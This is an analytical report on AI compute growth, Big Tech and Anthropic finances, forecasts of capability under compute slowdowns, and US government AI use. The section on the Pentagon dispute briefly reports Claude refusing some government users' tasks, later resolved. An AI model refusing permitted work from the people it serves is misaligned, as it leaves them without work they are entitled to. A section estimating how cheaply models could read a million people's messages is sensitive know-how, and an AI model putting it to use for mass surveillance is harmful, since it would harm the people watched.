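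When a site's power doubles every 10 months, its cost roughly doubles too, and spending cannot keep growing at that rate for as long as the technology could. Investment in data centres, AI hardware and networks was 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Three more doublings would bring it to 11%. The largest technology companies' capital expenditure was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they increasingly have to borrow or raise money from investors.

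Lenders and investors have so far been willing to fund the growth. In an August case study of Anthropic, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for the next year or so. Over a longer period, finance looks like the hardest of these limits to overcome, because it depends on AI revenue growing nearly as fast as the spending, while shortages of turbines or memory ease as manufacturers build more factories.

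### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run feasible by the end of the decade would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. They expected electricity and chip supply to be the tightest limits and considered single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts plausible by 2030.

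Colossus 2 passed the lower end of that range in 2026. At its latest size its peak 8-bit speed is about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If the whole site worked on one model for 100 days at 40% of that speed, it would complete

2.9 × 10^21 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 10^28 FLOP.

That is 20 times Grok 4's training compute and a twentieth of the 2030 figure. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it would increase by another factor of 20 in about 3.3 years, by early 2030.

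The power requirement is also within their range. If capacity per watt keeps doubling every 23 months, chips will do about three times as much computing per watt in three years. A 100-day run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would then need a site of about 8 gigawatts, but spreading the same computation over nine months would cut that to about 3. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site now expected, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

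The forecast has held up well about what is physically possible. It is less clear whether anyone will want such a run, since developers now use so much of their computing power for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference.

### What slower growth would do to capability

Better algorithms might not make up for slower growth in computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that algorithmic progress would slow as well, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

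Their model has two parts. The first makes the time horizon depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% rise in that product, then

growth of horizon = *γ* × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency),

with growth measured in doublings per year. The second part describes research:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

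*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is experimental compute. The exponent *λ* describes how much additional experiments speed up research, and *β* how much harder new ideas get to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. This rate is steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

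growth of efficiency = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of experimental compute.

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate *g*, the time horizon grows at *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*)*g*, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth in OpenAI's history since 2018, so they did not need to know each constant. The ratio was close to one. At that ratio, if compute growth fell from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the horizon would double every 9 months instead of every 7.

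The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, as reported in September 2025. These stay close to the old trend until about 2028 and then flatten. On this path, models reach a time horizon of one month at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place at the slower rate.

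Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing AI models of different sizes within the same family, as Ho and colleagues did. If *γ* is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, roughly followed this pattern across about four orders of magnitude of compute. One shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after a correction for the balance between parameters and training text, which differed between model sizes.

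This support is modest because Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer. A curved fit puts the one-week horizon seven years behind the trend instead of two.

The model's assumption of steady growth is a bigger problem. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up in 2024, while growth in new computing capacity, measured by worldwide sales, slowed down. This does not refute the model, because worldwide sales are not the same as one developer's research compute. But if horizons grew strictly in proportion to research compute, growth in that compute would have had to speed up about as much. Reasoning models are a more likely cause of the speed-up, and the equations leave out the compute they use for inference.

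Whitfill and colleagues also assume that only computing power limits research, not the number or ability of researchers. When they counted human researchers as a limit too, they found that halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45%. That calculation assumes that staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, as they have recently. It does not cover AI systems that do the research themselves, which could increase the supply of researchers much faster. Because the forecast excludes self-sustaining acceleration from the start, it is not evidence against it.

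*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper behind the time-horizon trend, gives a milder forecast, in which limits on compute slow the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms makes up part of the loss. The disagreement is about how far researchers can replace experiments with better ideas. METR also expects AI systems to take over much of AI research once their time horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the time from there to a one-month horizon.

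## Alphabet: how a company uses the computing power it buys

Alphabet designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, partly with AI's help. It trains its own models, the Gemini family, and puts them into its own products, including Google Search, YouTube and Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other companies. A reader can therefore follow one company's money from the purchase of hardware to the sale of a service.

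| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $102.3 billion | $127.6 billion | +25% |
| Search revenue | $56.6 billion | $63.4 billion | +12% |
| Cloud revenue | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion | +103% |
| Cloud operating profit | $3.6 billion | $11.1 billion | threefold |
| Capital expenditure | $24 billion | $51.4 billion | +114% |
| Free cash flow | $24.6 billion | −$9.1 billion | – |
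| Tokens processed per minute | under 8 billion | nearly 32 billion | over fourfold |

Capital expenditure is what a company spends on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Free cash flow is the cash from its operations minus that spending. The sales and profit figures come from Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), and the last two rows come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, gave the same 2026 figures for capital expenditure and cash flow on the earnings call, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes at length.

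### From dollars to tokens

Nearly all of the $51.4 billion went into technical infrastructure. Servers and networking equipment took about 65% of that and data centres the other 35%. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the same quarter, but Alphabet now sells some of these chips to other companies in TPU systems. Chips also take time to install, so most of the quarter's work must have run on hardware from earlier quarters.

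Nearly 32 billion tokens a minute is about 46 trillion a day. The figure covers requests made through an API, which lets other software call a model. It presumably leaves out much of the use inside Alphabet's own products, including the Gemini app, which has a billion users.

The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over roughly the same year. If Alphabet's grew at that rate, each unit of capacity processed over 1.5 times as many API tokens as before. This could be due to faster software, a shift of capacity from other work, or smaller models, which need fewer operations per token. Token counts are good evidence that people are using the hardware, but not of how much calculation it does or how useful the answers are.

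Alphabet also uses its models internally. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2024), told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. At Anthropic, Claude models wrote 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The companies may count differently, and neither figure measures how much better or cheaper the software is.

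### Cloud doubled while search slowed

Exame's *Dona do Google amplia queima de caixa* (2026) calculates that Cloud accounted for $15.6 billion of the $25.2 billion year-on-year increase in Alphabet's quarterly revenue. The division's operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%. A company with more computing power than it could rent out would normally have to cut prices, so the higher margin suggests that customers wanted the capacity. Alphabet attributes the growth to AI services, ordinary cloud services and sales of TPU systems, but the reported figures do not separate the three.

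The return is harder to see in search. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second, according to Pichai's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and then 12% in the third. Yet TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that the number of searches rose faster than at any time in the past five years, so revenue per search must have grown less than before, or fallen. Alphabet says that its AI features bring people back to search, which can be true even if a search that ends in an AI answer earns less from advertising.

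### Why profit rose while cash ran out

Alphabet's operating profit was $40.6 billion, 30% more than a year earlier, yet its free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. The difference comes mostly from accounting rules, which spread the cost of a server over its expected life of about six years. A company that pays $33 billion upfront for servers and networking therefore records a cost of only about $5.5 billion a year.

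Free cash flow fell by $34 billion in a year, about $27 billion of it because of higher capital expenditure. Another $5.2 billion of the fall came from paying a fine the European Commission had imposed in 2018. Without that payment, free cash flow would have been about −$4 billion. Net profit fell 25%, mainly because Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on shareholdings in other companies, including SpaceX. Data centres contributed little to the fall in profit.

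Alphabet can pay for this for some time. It held $265 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, after raising $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares during the quarter. At a net outflow of $9 billion a quarter, that would last about seven years. But the spending is still rising. Alphabet has kept its 2026 spending forecast at $195–205 billion, which implies $63–73 billion in the last quarter, and it expects a significant increase in 2027. It has also signed commitments to buy $924 billion of goods and services in the future, 1.8 times its current annual revenue, in addition to $152 billion in leases and other obligations.

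### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

The four largest buyers of data centres spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Growth in a year | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about 30% | $170 billion |
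| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | 84% | $720–740 billion |

These figures are Fitzgerald's, except for Microsoft's spending and its growth rate. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the spending, and the growth rate follows from the total. Amazon's amount includes warehouses and other assets besides computing. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of that amount, almost exactly what Alphabet spent.

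Together the four companies had free cash flow of $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Even so, Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

Microsoft was also the only one to lower its forecast for the year, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Revenue at its cloud service, Azure, grew 48%, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Meta has no comparable cloud business whose customers could pay for its data centres. It told investors that its Muse models need a great deal of computing power to run, and that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta is therefore buying hardware for a service that will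 become profitable only if it achieves this and also earns enough revenue.

### Anthropic, which rents

Anthropic's share prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, contains the first detailed accounts of a company that makes little besides frontier models. Anthropic rents most of its computing power. In the table, the computing costs for the first quarter of each year are derived from other figures in the prospectus, and the latest cost comes from Epoch AI.

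| | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.38 billion | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $0.9 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | nearly $10 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 251% | 71% | 48% | up to 59% |

Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter at only about $5 billion. That seems too low, because it would mean that the bill fell while revenue rose by almost half. Anthropic's other costs would also have had to grow 2.5-fold in three months to turn an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter into a loss of about $0.6 billion in the third.

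Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion, or about two thirds, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Revenue was $16.3 billion, nearly seven times the computing cost of serving customers.

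Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. By November it had $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due by the end of 2030. That total is eleven times Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, whereas Alphabet's purchase commitments are less than twice Alphabet's revenue. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported in September that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of an earlier, smaller total or had to pay it regardless of how much capacity it used.

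Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Most pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers were contractually committed to spending $10.8 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has begun offering discounts to customers who sign up for several years.

Renting also leaves Anthropic dependent on its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with computing power, sell models that compete with Claude, own shares in Anthropic and buy its products. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through their cloud businesses, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first. Partly for this reason,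 it has started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and buildings from partners for five years instead of buying cloud services. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) puts the rent at $125 billion before interest. Anthropic would then bear the risk of a fall in demand for the chips, much as Alphabet does now.

Some of Alphabet's own growth comes from this relationship. Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has agreed to buy about $114.5 billion of Google's cloud services over seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Critics call such arrangements circular, since a supplier's investment comes back to it as sales. The arrangement with Anthropic can't explain most of Google Cloud's growth so far. Anthropic's total computing bill for the third quarter was under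 $10 billion, and at least $3.75 billion of that should have gone to SpaceX, leaving at most about $6 billion for all other suppliers. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had grown by $15.6 billion. This estimate leaves out TPU systems that other firms buy to lease to Anthropic.

### Does hardware create the demand, or demand the hardware?

Two accounts of the boom lead to different predictions. In one, companies deploy AI because better and cheaper chips make new uses affordable. In the other, companies buy whatever hardware is available because they expect customers to pay for AI.

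| | Better hardware drives use | Expected demand drives buying |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases rise fastest | when computing gets cheaper | when sales forecasts rise, even if prices do not fall |
| Price of renting capacity at short notice | falls as better chips arrive | rises when forecasts were too low |
| Spare capacity | common, until someone finds a use for it | rare, unless forecasts were too high |

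Companies may buy more computing power because it gets cheaper or because they expect AI to succeed, and 2023 is the best year for telling these reasons apart. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly sales of computing capacity grew about sixfold that year. Performance per dollar barely improved, so cheaper computing can't have been the reason. Buyers had seen ChatGPT's success and expected more of it.

Rental prices also fit the second account. Anthropic warns that it may need more computing power at short notice, which would cost more and reduce its margins. It now pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, up from $1.25 billion under the first agreement in May, though for more capacity. Microsoft and Anthropic both say that customers want more than they can supply. Sellers have an interest in saying so, but Google Cloud's rising margin also suggests this.

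The hardware account better explains the speed of deployment. When customers are waiting for capacity, use grows as fast as suppliers can install chips, and late deliveries delay revenue. Performance per dollar has also improved much faster since mid-2024, so the 84% rise in spending is consistent with either account. Over several years, the two accounts are hard to separate. Anthropic's customers pay for models that could not have existed without earlier growth in training compute, and Meta's plan relies on the computing for each answer becoming cheaper.

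Expected demand therefore explains how much these companies order, and the supply of hardware explains how soon they can use what they order. The demand explanation predicts that purchases would fall if revenue forecasts fell, even if chips kept improving at the same rate. This prediction has not been tested yet, because revenue has so far kept growing.

### Firms outside the technology industry

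Whether the forecasts are right depends on what customers gain, and here the evidence is much weaker than the sales figures.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. In July 2026, 22% said yes, up from 18% eight months earlier. The survey gives a small shop the same weight as a corporation and does not measure how much a firm uses AI, so a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts as a user.

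Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census survey, which shows how much the result depends on which firms are surveyed and how the question is worded. Over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. They are not measuring these effects precisely and could easily miss a gain of half a percent, but large gains at most firms would be hard to miss.

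In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This lack of change is more credible because respondents judge their own companies and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so the survey is unlikely to understate the benefits.

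AI should help most in software, since programmers adopted it early and their output is easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose results MIT Sloan described in September, followed the work from writing code to finished products. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and faster coding helps little with those steps. According to the prospectus, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but these results suggest that this does not mean 45 times the output.

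These results are compatible with Alphabet's and Anthropic's sales, because a small group of heavy users can supply most of the revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic and about 250 spend $10 million or more. Some of Anthropic's largest customers have been technology companies, including Meta and Microsoft, which have recently been moving their staff to their own tools. Firms may also be paying for trials that they expect to benefit from later, and this spending will last only if the benefits appear.

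### What investors doubt

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it published its results, reducing its market value by about $500 billion. Profit and revenue were both below analysts' forecasts. Investors were also worried that AI answers would reduce revenue from search advertising, which still brings in twice as much as cloud. Analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after it reported free cash flow of −$42.4 billion over twelve months, while Microsoft's shares rose.

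The companies reply that the demand already exists. Pichai pointed to growth in cloud and searches, and to annualised revenue of half a trillion dollars. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that his company could fund its plan and that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. This is convincing evidence of present demand, but many of the commitments run into the 2030s, and no company has customers signed up for most of that period.

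Anthropic's revenue gives the best early sign of whether demand is weakening. It grew 147% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) asks whether demand for the company's products is nearing saturation. October's figures suggest it is not. Annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion that month, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), and three months at that rate would bring growth of 48%, about the same as in the third quarter. But this is only one month of data, and Anthropic expects growth to slow.

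Three weeks after Alphabet's fall, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and they rose about 18% on the first day of trading. It offered 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic (2026), worth about $94 billion at that price. It raised another $26 billion in a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, all of which sell it chips or computing power.

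## The United States government as a user of AI

Governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers of 2019. By early 2025 they owned about 15%, and companies' share had grown from under 40% to about 80%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found this shift in data on 470 machines worldwide, which make up only 10–20% of existing capacity. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share is probably lower.

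The American government is mostly a customer for AI. How it can use growing computing power depends on the price, how fast it can buy, the law, and whether suppliers agree to the use.

### The government's own machines

In 2019, the world's leading AI supercomputer belonged to the US Department of Energy. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s and cost about $200 million. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had about seven times as many chips, each about eight times as fast, which made it over 50 times as fast overall. Its hardware cost about 35 times as much.

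From 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading public supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year, while the performance of the leading company supercomputers grew 2.7-fold. The largest public one, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's performance, or roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 3% of what Colossus 2 had in late 2026.

The Energy Department also runs the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. It aims to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one AI platform for research. A month earlier, the department had announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice would have the computing power of about 230,000 H100 chips, roughly a sixth of Colossus 2's. These machines can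 be very useful for science, but they do not give the government its own frontier AI developer.

Pilz and colleagues point out that public bodies can also rent companies' machines through cloud services. Ownership figures therefore understate how much computing power a government can use, though the owner sets the terms for rented capacity.

### Maven: software that proposes targets

The Maven Smart System is command software that the American company Palantir supplies to the armed forces. Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a Reuters report from March 2026, explains what it does:

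1. It collects data from satellites, drones, radar, other sensors and intelligence reports.
2. It searches the data for possible targets, such as military vehicles, buildings and weapons stores, and marks them.
3. Military staff examine the candidates and choose among them.
4. A person approves the use of weapons.

Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract in 2024 allowed the Pentagon to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the maximum it can pay over the whole contract from $480 million to about $1.3 billion. The new maximum is about one month of the rent that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX.

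In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a permanent programme by the end of September. According to Income Magazine's *Pentagonul adoptă sistemul AI al Palantir ca program oficial al armatei americane*, permanent status would give Maven stable funding and make it easier for every branch of the military to adopt.

The military clearly uses Maven in war, since Newsbeast reports thousands of targeted operations, but its effect is much harder to establish. In an interview covered by Asianet Newsable's *Alex Karp Touts Palantir's Maven System Citing American Successes In Iran War*, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, credits Maven with making the campaigns in Iran and Venezuela more precise and reducing American deaths. Karp has a commercial interest in saying this because Palantir sells the system. Testing the claim would require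 knowing how many of the proposed targets were wrong, and how many of the right ones analysts would have found without Maven.

United Nations experts have warned of the legal and ethical risks of letting software identify targets without human intervention. Palantir replies that people choose and approve every target. Human approval is a safeguard only if the people responsible have time to examine each target, and a system that proposes targets faster can leave them less time.

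### GenAI.mil and the contracts of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic worth up to $200 million each, for a combined maximum of $800 million. Anthropic now spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about a week.

The Pentagon opened a chatbot service, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 for its 3 million military and civilian staff. It had a million unique users after two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. At the start of July, Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million users in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, but two months later the count was still only a little over 1.7 million.

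That is more than half the staff in nine months, but a count of unique users doesn't distinguish people who tried the service once from those who use it every day. Some of the growth came from orders to use the service. In January the Navy made GenAI.mil mandatory for sensitive unclassified work and told its units to switch by 30 April.

Most of the reported uses are office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* mentions memos, slides and award paperwork, and reports that some troops doubted the service did more than a commercial chatbot. Pentagon officials have also used the service to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). It handles sensitive but unclassified information. Officials do not intend its models for combat, for which the Pentagon is developing separate systems on classified networks.

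The best evidence of an effect is one example from the department's testimony to Congress, reported in Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). In six weeks, nine writers in an Army corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise. The same work traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. If the comparison is fair, the corps worked at least four times as fast with fewer people. But the department chose the example, and the drafting speed does not show whether the order was good.

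Staff also gained access to models long after they were announced. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT for the service on 9 February, but staff could not use it until 31 August. Two defence agencies must test a model's security before it can go on the platform. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 ECI points a year, so an agency that receives a model nearly seven months after ordering it is about eight points behind.

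### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first AI company to put frontier models on classified government networks. Its Claude models reportedly helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

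Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over the terms. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that current models are not reliable enough for the first and that the second violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that a private vendor should not decide how the military operates. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, gives most of the dates that follow.

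| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out where needed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces that he will designate the company a supply-chain risk. |
| 9 March | Anthropic files two lawsuits, in California and Washington. |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks Trump's order and one designation. |
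| 1 May | By this date eight other companies, including xAI and Google, have agreements for classified Pentagon systems. |
| 12–30 June | The Commerce Department reportedly bars foreign nationals from two new Claude models, then lifts the restriction. |
| 27 August | Lin permanently blocks the designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a second designation by two votes to one. |
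| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

Two courts could reach opposite results because Hegseth had used two different statutes. Lin found that he had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she relied partly on an internal Pentagon memorandum that raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. Days before the designation, Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Lin noted that this was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

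The majority in Washington, however, accepted that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term that the department considered essential. They also pointed out that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training as well as the contract. Claude had already refused some tasks from government users, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on it might fail to act. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She argued that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

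The worry about refusals has some basis, because a commander needs to know in advance what a system will do, but the facts behind it are weaker than they first appear. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

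Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and Lin said explicitly that it may choose any vendor. The main question is whether it may also exclude the company from its contractors' defence work. For now it may, because one valid designation is enough. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse based this prediction on three earlier cases in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive, which is little evidence for a forecast.

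Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since described restrictions that go well beyond the two exceptions Anthropic has stated publicly. In a television interview, he said that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The partisan blog Freedom Bunker quotes the interview at length in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### What the blacklisting changed

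The Pentagon could not drop Claude immediately. It kept using the model in the bombing campaign against Iran after talks had collapsed. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quoted a Washington Post report that called Claude "deeply embedded in the military's systems". By November, Michael said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war or supply-chain work.

The government had little financial leverage over the company. The full $200 million contract is worth slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic says that the exclusion has cost it billions in lost business, and some defence contractors did stop using Claude, but its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. Claude also became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's order, and some users reportedly deleted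 ChatGPT because OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon.

Civilian agencies have meanwhile bought more. On 27 October Anthropic announced a federal purchasing agreement that gives government bodies a 40% discount on usage, with no minimum commitment. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, and that use in federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. Both figures come from Anthropic, and the 20-fold growth could be from a very small base. The company also estimates that the discount could save the government $1 billion. This assumes the government will spend about $1.5 billion after the discount, which it has not committed to do.

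### Reading a million people's messages

Surveillance is where cheap computing most clearly changes what a state can do, because reading messages used to require people. Suppose that an agency already holds the messages of a million people, and that each of them writes 50 a day with an average length of 30 tokens. In a year that makes

10^6 × 50 × 30 × 365 ≈ 5.5 × 10^11 tokens.

In 2025 Google charged $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. At that price, a model could read all the messages for about $55,000. Anthropic charged $5 for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the end of that year, which would bring the bill to $2.7 million. (Anthropic's terms forbid this use.)

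If people read the messages instead, all 18 billion or so, at five seconds each, the work would occupy 12,700 full-time readers for a year. At an assumed salary of $50,000, they would cost over $630 million, more than 10,000 times as much as the small model.

The agency would not need much hardware of its own either. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 9 × 10^21 FLOP for the year's messages. One H100 would process them in about 130 days at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, which is plausible because the chip can handle many messages at once. About 120 of these chips could process the messages of the whole US population.

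The calculation leaves out most of what a real programme would involve:

- **Collection.** The agency has to get the messages first. Many apps encrypt them so that even the company running the service cannot read them.
- **Errors and staff.** If the model wrongly flags one message in a thousand, it produces 50,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, about 300 people would have to work full-time to check them, at a cost of $15 million a year.
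- **Law.** American authorities generally need a warrant or a similar court order to intercept private messages. They face much looser rules for data that they can buy from commercial brokers, such as records of where a phone has been.

Under these assumptions, checking false alarms costs about 280 times as much as the small model. Halving the price of computing would save the agency about $27,000, compared with $7.6 million from halving the number of false alarms. The stronger model would pay for itself if it prevented just under a fifth of the false alarms. Past growth in computing power made such a programme affordable, and further growth would help mainly by improving the models.

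### Which limit binds

The government has bought little frontier AI. For office work, the main limit has been procurement. Millions of people already used ChatGPT, but getting it onto a military platform caused a delay. Price does not explain the low level of buying, because the government's contracts are small by the standards of the companies it buys from, and using AI to read messages costs less than the staff who would act on the results.

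A supplier can limit what the government does with AI when no competitor offers an equivalent model. Anthropic's refusal disrupted the Pentagon for some months, but by May eight other companies had agreed to work on its classified systems. Project Maven also continued after Google withdrew from it in 2018 following staff protests. However, officials who had blacklisted Anthropic continued to discuss its Mythos model with the company, because Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software.

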